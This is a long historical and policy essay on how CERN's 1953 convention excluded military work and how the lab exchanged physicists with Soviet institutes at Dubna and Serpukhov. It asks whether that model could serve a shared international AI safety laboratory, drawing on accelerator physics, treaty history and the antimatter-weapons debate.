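# CERN's exclusion of military work and its East–West physics exchange as a template for AI

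## CERN, Dubna and the idea of a CERN for AI

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory in Geneva that 25 states jointly fund and govern. Its founding treaty, which twelve European states signed in 1953, bars it from military work. During the Cold War, CERN exchanged physicists and equipment with laboratories in the Soviet Union while most of its member states belonged to a military alliance against that country.

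Both facts have made CERN an attractive model for people who want governments to cooperate on artificial intelligence. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces public use of the phrase "CERN for AI" to a 2017 summit in Geneva, where the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested the idea. GCSP lists as open questions whether such a body should train the most capable AI models, build socially useful applications or do fundamental and safety research. It also leaves open whether the body should be a single site, a network or a fund, and who should belong to it. The version that draws most on the Cold War history is a safety research laboratory that rival powers could share.

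### What CERN does and who runs it

CERN builds and operates accelerators, which use electric fields to push charged particles, usually protons, to nearly the speed of light. In a circular accelerator, magnets bend the particles' path so that they pass through the same fields repeatedly and gain energy on every turn. The particles then strike a fixed target or a second beam travelling the other way. Part of the collision energy turns into new particles, most of which decay almost at once, and physicists identify them from their decay products. Higher-energy collisions can produce heavier particles, so physicists have kept building larger machines.

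Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The Cold War machines ran from hundreds of millions of electronvolts (MeV) to tens of billions (GeV). CERN's current flagship, the Large Hadron Collider, is a ring 27 kilometres around that has accelerated protons to 6.5 trillion electronvolts each. That is only about a millionth of a joule, but it is extremely concentrated because a proton is so small. CERN's *What is an accelerator?* compares it to the energy of a safety pin dropped from two centimetres, which if anything overstates it.

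A Council of the member states governs the laboratory. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each state may send two delegates and has one vote, regardless of how much it contributes. Most decisions require a simple majority, the budget two thirds, and the admission of a new member unanimity. The Director-General and the staff may not accept instructions from any government. States contribute roughly in proportion to national income. CERN puts the members' total for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0%, Italy 9.6% and Estonia 0.17%.

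CERN spends much of this money on the accelerators and covers only part of the cost of the experiments. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, more than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities, and funding agencies from member and non-member countries finance, build and run the experiments they collaborate on. The United States takes part on these terms, as a Council observer, not a member. This arrangement matters to the Cold War history because it lets a laboratory take in a foreign team without admitting the team's government as a member.

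### Two laboratories near Moscow

Popular accounts often merge CERN's two main Soviet partners into one. They were different institutions with different owners, some 200 kilometres apart.

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is at Dubna, north of Moscow. Eleven socialist states founded it in March 1956: the Soviet Union, seven European allies, China, Mongolia and North Korea. The Soviet government supplied the site and two accelerators, a 680 MeV machine and a 10 GeV machine that was still under construction. The larger one had a 36,000-tonne magnet and, according to JINR's *History*, held the world energy record for almost three years, until CERN's proton synchrotron overtook it. Like CERN, JINR is an intergovernmental body, and each member state has one vote on its governing committee. But CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)* describes the institute as mainly funded by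 Russia, whereas CERN does not depend on any one state to that degree. JINR now lists fifteen members, including Russia, North Korea, Vietnam and Egypt. Three other members, Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia, also belong to CERN.

The Institute for High Energy Physics, or IHEP, belonged to the Soviet state alone. It is in Protvino, south of Moscow and 15 kilometres from Serpukhov, and Western physicists usually called it Serpukhov. The Soviet government decided to build it in 1958, and it became a separate institute in 1963. On the night of 14 October 1967, its accelerator, the U-70, accelerated protons to 76 GeV, then a world record. CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003) adds that a visiting CERN delegation had just told its hosts that reaching that energy would take more work and time.

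The two are easily confused because IHEP drew many of its people from Dubna, including its first director, Anatoly Logunov. But JINR's physicists were guests at Serpukhov. JINR signed an agreement with IHEP in 1966 and later opened its own department there. Volodko and Sychkov (2023), in *JINR – IHEP cooperation*, credit JINR scientists with more than 50 of the roughly 175 experiments that IHEP had approved since 1967. CERN needed a separate agreement, which it signed with the Soviet state committee for atomic energy in July 1967. A CERN physicist at Dubna was therefore visiting an international organisation with its own charter, while one at Serpukhov was a guest of the Soviet government.

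### The terms on the AI side

The AI models discussed here are programs that developers train instead of writing by hand. Training repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the program does its tasks well. The cost of training goes into producing these weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and these models are called "open-weight". A thief or a guest can copy a set of weights without removing the original, whereas Dubna's magnet was too large to smuggle out of the country.

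A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the label soon passes to newer models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks. If that gap holds, abilities that only a few companies' models have today will be in models anyone can download within about a year.

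AI safety research is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and limiting the harm they can do. It covers both accidents and abuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The Singapore document divides the field into four areas: risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Risk assessment covers what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Development means building systems that are trustworthy and secure from the start, and control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for failures that still occur, for example by patching vulnerable software faster.

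A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. A computer that sorts collision data can also run calculations for a weapons designer, and a physicist who learns to build fast electronics gains knowledge that may be useful to a missile engineer. Almost any advanced equipment is dual-use to some degree, so the important question is how much a particular item would add to what a military can already do.

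The corresponding worry with AI is weapons-relevant capability, meaning a system's ability to help someone build, guide or carry out an attack, including a cyberattack. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The Singapore document, also by Bengio and colleagues, describes new models that raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The ability to find vulnerabilities helps both defenders who want to repair them and attackers who want to break in.

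### A rule and an exchange

Talk of a "CERN for AI" that rivals could share borrows two things from CERN at once, and they are separable.

Article II of CERN's convention limits the laboratory to fundamental research, excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. This exclusion rule governs work inside one organisation, and would make just as much sense in a laboratory whose members were all close allies and that never admitted anyone else.

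CERN's convention excluded military work but did not require the organisation to exchange people and equipment with the Soviet Union. Members agreed to ease the movement of people and information for CERN's own purposes, but each could withhold anything it thought would harm its security. Cooperation with outside bodies was optional and needed a two-thirds vote of the Council. The convention came into force in 1954, about three years before CERN's scientific relations with Dubna began, which CERN dates to 1957. Those relations were put on a formal footing in 1963. Until 1990, going through Dubna was the only way for many East European scientists to take part in CERN's research, and the exclusion of military work could not have given them that access.

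An exchange can also run without a reliable rule on the other side, since Article II binds only CERN. JINR has its own peace clause in the *Charter of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1999), which lets people use the institute's results "only for peaceful purposes". This clause restricts what others do with the results, and an institute has little control over that once they are published. CERN's rule instead restricts what the laboratory works on, which an outsider can partly check by looking at its programme.

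Whether the Dubna clause means much in practice is now disputed. Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, argues that JINR is deeply embedded in the missile and drone industry in its town through staff training, technology transfer and joint projects. Hryn'ova, a particle physicist at the French research agency CNRS, draws on JINR's published research plans, a local history by Dubna's former mayor and sanctions records. This is the argument of a single author who wants tighter sanctions, and such sources can more easily show close ties between institutions than prove that particular research ended up in a particular missile. Ukraine had already imposed sanctions on JINR in August 2025. JINR's spokesperson gave no comment when Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts* (2026) reported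 the allegations. The exchange has meanwhile continued despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN suspended JINR's observer status after the invasion in 2022, but in 2024 its Council kept the cooperation agreement for five more years, and Physics World counts 321 JINR scientists associated with CERN under it.

An AI laboratory could likewise forbid weapons work but admit only allies, or it could welcome researchers from a rival power whose own institutes also do weapons work. Evidence that CERN's exclusion of military work succeeded is therefore not evidence that its East–West exchange did, or the reverse.

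It is also unclear whether the exclusion rule in Article II explains CERN's reputation as a laboratory free of weapons work. The rule may have kept out military projects that some government would otherwise have brought to a large, well-funded centre full of nuclear physicists. Or high-energy collisions may have had so little to offer weapons designers that nobody would have proposed such projects anyway. Evidence that a member state wanted military work done in Geneva and that the rule prevented it would support the first explanation. The second would be more plausible if the weapons programmes of the time, which were under no such rule, made little use of this physics.

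It matters a great deal for AI whether CERN's East–West exchange was possible because of its rule against military work or because its physics was remote from weapons. If the rule made it possible, a well-drafted clause might do the same for another subject. Otherwise, the same clause in an AI laboratory's charter would help only to the extent that AI safety research is also remote from weapons. Researchers from both sides of the present rivalry think they can share a good deal. The Singapore document, whose more than 100 contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Yet the priorities that Bengio and colleagues set out include harder tests of AI's offensive cyber abilities. They also include deliberately retraining openly released models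 for harm to find out what they could then do, which requires someone to build the harmful version. Other items on the same list, such as measuring how readily chatbots flatter users' delusions, seem about as remote from weapons as anything CERN has done, so the clause's usefulness may well differ from one part of the field to another.

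## How military work was written out of CERN, 1949–1954

CERN's founders settled on accelerators about two years before any government signed the clause against military work. This timing matters in judging whether the clause kept weapons research out of Geneva or only recorded a choice physicists and diplomats had already made.

### From Lausanne to a provisional council

The first public proposal came in December 1949, at a European cultural conference in Lausanne. Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate in physics, could not attend, so Raoul Dautry, who ran France's atomic energy commission, read his message. De Broglie wanted a laboratory that stood outside and above the participating nations, with equipment none of them could afford alone. He thought states would pool their efforts more easily in science than elsewhere because fewer national and material interests were at stake. His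 message did not mention nuclear physics, but Dautry raised it in his own speech, and the conference passed a resolution that stressed the peaceful side of the subject.

Lew Kowarski, one of the physicists who had promoted the project from the start, explains in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that governments were ready to spend money on atomic energy, but that it also made them secretive and inclined to work alone. In his account, the founders therefore looked for a field that avoided the "taboos on uranium fission" but was close enough to atomic energy for its successes to help the national programmes, and so to attract government money. By June 1950 they saw high-energy physics as the obvious candidate. They also had a scientific reason to want it, because an accelerator in California had been producing discoveries since 1947 and no European country would pay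 to keep up alone.

In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, took the idea to a conference in Florence held by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that Rabi proposed a nuclear physics laboratory with a cyclotron, an early type of circular accelerator, as the first of several "pure research laboratories". A British delegate suggested funding it with Marshall Plan money, and some delegates were already thinking of Switzerland as the site. The resolution authorised UNESCO's director-general to encourage regional research centres but named no field of science.

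Pierre Auger, the French physicist in charge of natural science at UNESCO, turned this into a project. He picked physicists to serve in a personal capacity and report to him, whereas organisers of such bodies usually asked governments to appoint official experts. These consultants, from eight countries, first met in May 1951. They discussed two accelerators, one as powerful as any in the world and a smaller one of proven design that would let Europeans start experiments early.

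Governments first took part that December, at a conference in Paris. UNESCO had invited all its European members, but the East European ones did not reply. Time magazine described the plan as a laboratory where all work would be published and nobody would be concerned with atomic bombs. In the following months, eleven governments signed an agreement that set up a provisional council to plan the laboratory. But the agreement had no clause on military work or publication. It mentioned only the progress of "fundamental science" and the study of high-energy particles, so in early 1952 military work was excluded only by the choice of subject.

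### Why there was no reactor

The alternative was a laboratory with a nuclear reactor as well as an accelerator. The chain reaction in a uranium reactor can supply power, but it also produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. According to *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004), many Europeans at first thought Rabi was proposing both machines. The misunderstanding was natural because his model was Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which was about to have both a large accelerator and a reactor. Rabi wanted to copy the way Brookhaven was run, with nine universities sharing equipment that none could afford alone.

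Rabi insisted that a reactor would wreck a joint European laboratory, because each government would put its national interest and its private atomic dealings with Washington first and hold back from its partners. West Germany was also a problem, because its occupiers had banned applied nuclear physics and reactor construction there in 1946. The French were promoting a reactor anyway. Krige (2005), replying to critics in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, argues that Rabi meant to signal American disapproval of that plan, which would have shut the Germans out.

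Strasser (2009), in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe*, points out that several European states, including Switzerland, had atomic bomb programmes at the time. They had every reason to keep reactor work at home. Accelerators were of little use to weapons designers, so governments also gave up little by agreeing to share them. Pacifism was not a major reason for excluding military work. The French reactor is the closest any member state came in the founding years to wanting militarily relevant equipment in the shared laboratory, and it was dropped through diplomacy before anyone had signed a rule against military work. This supports the view that the rule recorded an earlier choice, although a research reactor is still some way from a weapons project.

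### The Swiss conditions

Switzerland was a likely host from early on, which gave it unusual leverage for a small contributor. In October 1951 its government consulted Swiss physicists. Most wanted the laboratory, but some feared that military interests would take away their say over its research and their freedom to share results. They saw the American national laboratories as a warning. The president of the Swiss physics society wanted the project to avoid anything military and to be open to every nation.

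The Swiss government turned these wishes into instructions for its delegation to the Paris conference. Switzerland would take part only if the organisation was open to all European countries, including those in the East, kept nothing secret and had purely scientific and civilian aims. Strasser notes that the government objected to military research with other countries, since that would breach neutrality, but not to military research that Switzerland did by itself.

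Albert Picot, a Geneva politician in the delegation, thought openness would enforce the exclusion of military work. He wanted to keep the negotiations at UNESCO, which he called a "glass house" that nobody could suspect of hiding military secrets. He argued to the Swiss parliament that countries build atomic bombs in extremely secret places, and that CERN would not be such a place.

Membership caused more trouble. Outside the formal sessions in Paris, French and Italian delegates said they wanted only Western members, partly because they expected Eastern physicists to learn a great deal and contribute little. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, feared "a new organization of the Western bloc" and was prepared to give up the seat if CERN became one. Britain then had the word "European" removed from the description of states that could join, because it wanted membership open to the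 Commonwealth and the United States. Only Switzerland voted against the change.

The compromise let any country apply but gave every existing member a veto. CERN's 1953 convention therefore requires a unanimous vote to admit new members, which it describes only as "other States". On paper, Poland and the United States were equally eligible, and any member could block either. Strasser quotes Krige as saying that this "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity". Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto's *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* is more favorable, treating the missing word as having strengthened CERN's position in neutral Switzerland. It may have done so later, but that is a poor guide to what the founders intended, since the most neutral government involved voted against the deletion.

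### The Geneva vote

The provisional council chose Geneva in October 1952 over sites near Copenhagen, Paris and Arnhem. CERN's *Where to build?* attributes the choice to the city's central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organisations already there.

Geneva's communists, organised as the Swiss Workers' Party, collected 7,634 signatures for an initiative to ban any nuclear physics institute from the canton. They warned of health risks and argued that CERN would tie Switzerland to the Western bloc and make Geneva a target in the next war. The worry about neutrality went well beyond the party. Genève internationale's *CERN* recounts that William Rappard, who had helped bring the League of Nations to the city, doubted whether a country at war would respect Swiss territory with such an institute on it.

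CERN's supporters spoke in halls across the canton, and on 28 June 1953 voters rejected the ban by 16,539 to 7,332, with about 69% against. *CERN and Switzerland* (2024), from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), traces the clauses on military work and publication to the arguments of this campaign, which entered the convention "by Swiss demand". A Swiss role is plausible, but the clauses can hardly have originated in the campaign, because the Swiss had made the same demands in November 1951 and the provisional council was already discussing a draft convention in January 1953. Most of the scientists involved were also pressing for the same thing.

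The convention opened for signature on 1 July 1953, three days after the vote. To enter into force, it needed ratification by seven states, including Switzerland, that together would pay at least three quarters of the budget. Builders broke ground at Meyrin, outside Geneva, in May 1954, before the organisation legally existed. The convention entered into force on 29 September.

### What Article II requires

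The first sentence of Article II commits CERN to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and "research essentially related thereto". The second phrase presumably covers engineering, since this kind of physics requires designing magnets and electronics. Words like "pure" and "fundamental" would settle few arguments on their own, but the paragraphs that follow confine CERN to a listed programme that an outsider can check, with two accelerators, one of about 600 MeV and one of more than 10 GeV.

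The second sentence begins with the exclusion: the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, prints the convention's equally authentic French text beside the English in *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953). The French is blunter and has CERN abstain from all activity for military ends. In both languages the exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, not on whether an army might find the results useful. CERN would not break the rule if a missile engineer later borrowed the design of one of its detectors.

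The rule also didn't cover what CERN's guests did outside their work there. *The Protest that Never Was*, by Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, recounts that the American theorist Murray Gell-Mann advised the US government on bombing strategy in Vietnam while working at CERN as a guest. This angered people across Western Europe, but the advice was not part of CERN's work.

The sentence ends by stating that CERN's results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available", with no exception for security. Members may withhold sensitive information that they hold themselves, but not CERN's findings.

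The duty to publish supports the exclusion in two ways. A government that pays for weapons research usually wants to know something its rivals do not, and published results give it no such lead, so it would do better to spend the money at home. The duty also makes military work easier to notice, which is the effect Picot had in mind. Military projects need secrecy, so a locked building or an unpublished experiment at CERN would be a warning sign even to someone who could not judge the physics.

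Publication offers only limited protection, though. Everyone gets the same text, but a country with a weapons programme and the engineers to staff it can do more with that text than a country without them. Publication also helps only when the danger lies in one side having a secret. If a result is dangerous in anyone's hands, as some results in AI may be, publishing it makes matters worse.

Article II leaves a good deal out. It does not define military work. Nobody has the job of inspecting the laboratory for it, and there is no specific penalty. The nearest thing to enforcement lies elsewhere in the convention:

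- Two thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. This fits the case awkwardly, because the ban on military work is an obligation of CERN and not of its members. A government that leaned on the Director to take on weapons work would, however, breach its own duty not to influence the staff.
- A member that disagrees with another about what the convention means can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice if the Council cannot settle it.

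The article also does not limit what member states do with the results, so Britain and France could use anything they learned from CERN in their own weapons programmes. JINR's peace clause does try to limit how its members use results.

By the late 1960s CERN wanted a second laboratory with a far larger accelerator, and the members rewrote the provisions on programmes, voting and directors. The amended text, in force since January 1971, kept the founders' 1953 wording of the first paragraph of Article II unchanged. It also closed a small gap. The 1953 text let two thirds of the members add a supplementary programme but did not specify its subject, so they could in principle have added a research reactor. The revision requires any CERN laboratory to be one for high-energy particles.

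Every member had to accept the changes in writing, so any of them could have pressed for looser wording on military work, but none got it. This is only weak evidence that the rule was restraining anyone, because governments also leave a rule alone when it doesn't stop them from doing anything they want to do.

### How neutral the laboratory was

Krige mainly argues that CERN served American foreign policy from the beginning. The State Department had authorised Rabi's Florence proposal, and Rabi named West Germany as a possible member. A shared laboratory without a reactor would let German physics recover while confining it to non-military research. This suited the United States, which was using the Marshall Plan to try to rebuild Western Europe, including Germany, as a barrier to communism.

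The United States also had a military interest in European basic research. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb early in 1950, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work. It suited the United States for Europeans to carry on with basic research meanwhile, in the open, where Americans could read it. Alan Waterman, the head of the US National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that the atomic bomb and radar had grown out of discoveries made abroad. In a State Department report of May 1950, a panel that included Rabi wrote that American scientists could also use ordinary technical discussion to find out discreetly how capable their Soviet and other colleagues were.

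None of this required military work in Geneva. CERN could comply fully with Article II while a nuclear power valued it partly for military reasons, and its duty to publish increased its military value. Krige gives strong evidence of why Washington liked the idea, but weaker evidence of what it gained. He suggests that CERN could serve as a base for informal intelligence, but does not describe a case in which it did.

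French communists made a cruder version of the charge in 1953. Their press presented CERN as the product of that same State Department report and called Auger an international agent, as Hof and colleagues describe in their history of the accelerator exchanges. An anonymous pamphlet called CERN an American plan to take over science and complained that it had deliberately kept out communist physicists such as Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whom the French government had dismissed as head of its atomic programme in 1950. The critics had interests of their own, since Joliot-Curie's wife Irène was leading a rival national laboratory at Orsay. They were right that American officials saw uses for CERN, but there is no comparable evidence for a Geneva communist leader's further claim that it would do military research for the United States. Soviet officials later took a similar view of CERN's origins.

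In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), Herwig Schopper, a former Director-General of CERN, argues that Krige gives Rabi too large a part. He points out that European physicists and politicians had been working on the idea before Florence, and that Rabi "bowed out" once the resolution had passed. Krige replies that he was explaining American motives, not assigning credit. Both can be right, since the Europeans wanted large machines, a say in their own research and a concrete example of European unity, and the Americans had reasons to welcome all of these.

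CERN's Swiss site is better evidence of neutrality than the membership terms, because the Swiss government set conditions for hosting CERN and was ready to lose it. But a neutral site could also serve Western aims. According to Physics Today's review of Krige's later book, *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*, Krige showed that planners chose sites like Geneva partly to make European science apolitical and "decidedly Western-leaning". Switzerland had just agreed, under American pressure, to restrict its exports to Eastern Europe. Of the twelve founding members, eight belonged to NATO, and the only communist state was Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow.

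CERN's managers restricted their own staff to preserve the appearance of neutrality. From 1955 the staff rules forbade public political statements that might harm the organisation. Hof and colleagues report in their study of protest at the laboratory that 900 CERN workers signed a petition in 1964 for the release of political prisoners in South Africa, and that the management barred its organiser from publicising it.

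## Why high-energy physics could be kept apart from weapons work

European governments gave up little by agreeing to keep weapons work out of CERN, because a large accelerator was of little use to a weapons designer. This is fairly clear from the numbers for the particles and the machines, but not for the physicists, who took their skills with them when they changed jobs.

A field of research can be remote from weapons in one respect and close to them in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

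1. Do the results help anyone build weapons?
2. Can the equipment do weapons work at a useful scale?
3. Do the people carry skills that weapons programmes want?
4. Could an outsider notice if someone diverted the work to military ends?

For particle physics, the short answers are no, no, yes, and "it depends what someone diverts".

### Collisions at the wrong energy

Nuclear reactors and atomic bombs both run on fission, in which a heavy nucleus such as uranium absorbs a neutron and splits. La Radioactivité's *Fission energy*, from a French nuclear physics institute, puts the energy of one fission at about 200 MeV, most of which goes into the two large fragments. The neutrons released carry only about 5 MeV in total, or roughly 2 MeV each, and keep the chain reaction going by splitting other nuclei.

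CERN's proton synchrotron accelerated protons to 28.3 GeV in December 1959, according to CERN Courier's *CERN's proton synchrotron turns 60* (2020). Each proton therefore had as much energy as 140 fissions release, and about 14,000 times as much as a typical fission neutron.

CERN's results were of little use to weapons designers because its collisions were at such high energies. A designer needs to know how nuclei behave when neutrons of a few MeV or less hit them, and physicists can measure that with much smaller machines. Collisions at 28 GeV mostly produce short-lived particles that play no part in a chain reaction.

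Some of CERN's work is less remote from weapons. Since 2001 the laboratory has run a neutron source that, according to CERN's *n_TOF*, covers energies from a few thousandths of an electronvolt to several GeV. That range includes the neutrons in reactors and bombs, so the argument from energy does not apply to these measurements. But CERN has to publish its results, so they give no single country a private advantage.

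### Neutrons from a beam and from a reactor

A reactor matters to a weapons programme because its neutrons turn uranium into plutonium. An accelerator could in principle make some plutonium too, because fast protons knock neutrons out of a heavy target such as lead.

At first the CERN machine delivered about 30 billion protons in each pulse. *The CERN 25 GeV Proton Synchrotron* (Hanke and Hübner, 2020) gives a rate of 10 to 12 pulses a minute. At 12 pulses a minute, that is 6 billion protons a second. CERN's present neutron source gets about 300 neutrons from every proton that hits its lead target. At that yield, the 1960 beam would have produced 1.8 trillion neutrons a second.

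*Reactor Power Calculation*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, gives a reactor's fission rate as 31.2 billion a second for each watt of power. Each fission releases 2.45 neutrons on average, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Physics of Uranium and Nuclear Energy*, so one watt corresponds to about 76 billion neutrons a second. On these figures, the CERN beam was equivalent to a reactor running at 24 watts.

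A large reactor, which might produce a billion watts of heat, would release about 40 million times as many neutrons per second as the beam. CERN would have had to run its accelerator continuously for about sixteen months to match one second of the reactor's output.

The estimate overstates the accelerator's neutron output, because the first experiments used small targets inside the ring rather than a block of lead. It also overstates the number of neutrons available from the reactor, which needs one from every fission to sustain the chain reaction. Both corrections are small compared with a factor of 40 million.

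Later improvements did not close the gap either. *Fifty years of the CERN Proton Synchrotron* (Gilardoni and Manglunki, 2013) reports that CERN eventually raised the number of protons per pulse a thousandfold, to 30 trillion. At the original pulse rate, the reactor would still be ahead by a factor of about 40,000.

A reactor produces far more neutrons than an accelerator because its chain reaction multiplies itself and releases energy already stored in the uranium, whereas an accelerator has to draw the energy for every proton from the electricity grid. The 1960 beam carried only about 27 watts, although the machine needed up to 32 megawatts at the peak of each pulse. CERN's founders left out the reactor, which would have produced nearly all of the laboratory's neutrons.

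### Physicists as a reserve

Governments could still find high-energy physics useful for its physicists. A country with a few thousand physicists who can design magnets, fast electronics and large calculations can move some of them to weapons work in an emergency, as the United States and Britain did in the Second World War. Paying for accelerators kept them in practice without giving them access to secrets.

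There is good evidence that physics funding was linked to national security, especially in the United States. *Defending against nuclear weapons* (Schweber, 2007) describes how the Cold War made physicists part of national security in both superpowers, while nuclear and high-energy physics received lavish funding.

Schweber's main example is Robert Wilson, an American accelerator builder who in the 1950s proposed using mobile accelerators as a defence against atomic bombs. Wilson took the idea from strong focusing, a way of keeping a beam narrow that allowed much lighter magnets. CERN's designers learned of the method on a visit to Brookhaven in 1952 and built their synchrotron around it. The same advance therefore led to both a peaceful laboratory's main machine and a military proposal, though nobody is known to have built Wilson's defence.

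Politicians sometimes linked high-energy physics to national security. Physics Today reported in 1965 that Congressman Price had told high-energy physicists they owed society "adequate repayment", and had listed increased national security as the first form of repayment. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator under construction in Texas. The Wilson Quarterly's *Changed partnership* quotes Senator Dave Durenberger as saying he would have been willing to keep paying for it if the country had still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union and the project had improved national security.

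Neither of them mentioned a reserve of experts, and prestige would explain Durenberger's remark about as well as a reserve would. Hof and colleagues find that governments backed ever more powerful accelerators to assert scientific leadership, which they could do without expecting the accelerators to yield weapons or weapons designers. Keeping such a reserve was probably one motive among several, and the evidence for it is mostly American. The closest evidence from CERN is Kowarski's recollection that the founders wanted a field whose successes would help the national atomic programmes.

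Techniques also moved between civilian and military work. Gilardoni and Manglunki note that CERN based its first linear accelerator on a British one built for the atomic research centre at Harwell, and that its radio-frequency technology came from wartime radar. Fast detectors and the computers that processed their data could be useful well outside physics, so Western governments later argued over selling such equipment to Soviet laboratories.

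However, a country gets much of these skills from any good physics department. One physicist, replying anonymously to a 1987 survey on military uses of antimatter, pointed out that military research also depends on a steady supply of ordinary science graduates. The skills do link high-energy physics to weapons, but a government could not remove that link without also closing its universities.

### Gsponer's criticism

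André Gsponer, who started work at CERN in 1971 and later directed a small independent institute in Geneva, has argued for decades that accelerator research has military uses. In *The Physics of high-intensity high-energy Particle Beam Propagation in open Air*, Gsponer (2009) claims that civilian laboratories can develop and test most of the components of a space-based beam weapon, so military laboratories only have to combine them and adapt them to the battlefield.

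*The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* quotes an earlier commentary in which Gsponer wrote that progress in accelerators with lower energies but very high currents was opening up applications in nuclear energy and weaponry. The neutron calculation above does not address these machines. CERN's beam may have been far too weak for military use, but someone else could still apply what its engineers learned to a different kind of accelerator.

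Gsponer's best example is Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, which set up an accelerator division in 1978 whose projects included a beam weapon for use in space. That year, CERN's linear accelerator (linac) group invited Los Alamos physicists to help start up its new linac and let them use raw data before publication. The Los Alamos group also designed beam optics with a computer program that physicists at CERN and two American laboratories had written. Then CERN asked Los Alamos to help build a new type of injector, the device that feeds particles into a linac, because Los Alamos had a milling machine precise enough to shape the parts.

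These contacts were real, and Gsponer found them in Los Alamos's own progress reports. What they show about CERN is less clear:

- The passage about the raw data comes from a chapter on the beam weapon, but it gives the urgent reason for the visit as FMIT, a planned facility for testing fusion reactor materials.
- Gsponer writes that Los Alamos needed CERN because it could test the injector on the most advanced linac in the world. Gilardoni and Manglunki record that CERN put its first injector of this type on the old linac, in 1984. By Gsponer's own account, Los Alamos had installed one on its test machine in November 1982.

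This looks to me more like accelerator builders doing each other favours than a hidden test programme, although a weapons laboratory benefits either way.

Article II did not prevent the contacts, because CERN's purpose was to improve its own injector. The contacts produced little, mainly because beam weapons proved very hard to make practical, and no country is known to have put one into service.

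The better-known dispute was about antimatter, which releases energy when it and ordinary matter meet and destroy each other. In July 1986 physicists at CERN trapped antimatter for the first time, for a few minutes, and that year Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni warned in a French magazine that it could lead to new weapons. The US Air Force was already paying for small studies of antimatter, mainly as a rocket fuel.

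Marek Thee, a peace researcher in Oslo, sent the article to 29 physicists in April 1987 and asked whether such weapons were feasible and whether they might arrive within five to seven years. *Antimatter Technology for Military Purposes* (Thee, 1988) contains replies from 22 of them, most of whom were sceptical. Frank von Hippel of Princeton answered the three questions with "Unfeasible in the foreseeable future", "Wrong" and "Ridiculous". Klaus Gottstein, a German physicist, estimated that production was a million times too small even with CERN's new facility. Bertrand Feld of MIT thought any application was at least three or four decades away.

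Some of the replies were more about CERN than antimatter. Jorma Miettinen, a Finnish radiochemist, found the article scientifically sound but rejected its suggestion that Americans could use CERN for disguised military research, since all the work there was open. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, thought moving a few antiprotons from CERN to a military project in the United States was conceivable technically but not politically. Philip Smith, a Dutch physicist, was also skeptical of antimatter weapons but wanted CERN's member states to press for a ban on sending antimatter to any laboratory that would not promise to keep it out of weapons work. He reasoned that such a ban could do no harm if the idea was ridiculous.

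*Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)* recounts that Georges Charpak, a Nobel laureate and Gsponer's first boss at CERN, dismissed the authors as "illuminati" in a 1997 book.

Thee conceded that the questionnaire had focused too much on the near future and that the physicists were less dismissive about the long term. Thee also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, had called the idea of atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bomb. Nearly four decades after the survey, nobody is known to have built an antimatter weapon. The sceptics were right about the period Thee asked about, and Feld's estimate has held up well so far.

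### What an outsider could notice

Military use of CERN's accelerator would have been hard to hide. By the end of 1965, according to Hanke and Hübner, nine experiments were sharing its protons, so a team that took a large share would have had to explain why to the other eight. A much stronger beam would also have been noticeable because it needs more shielding. In the 1980s CERN moved its first linac back by about 12 metres, partly to fit in a wall 5 metres thick.

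Outsiders could watch CERN's accelerator because the laboratory published its work and let in physicists from many countries. Size alone does not make an accelerator visible, since the Soviet Union built the first one at Dubna in secret.

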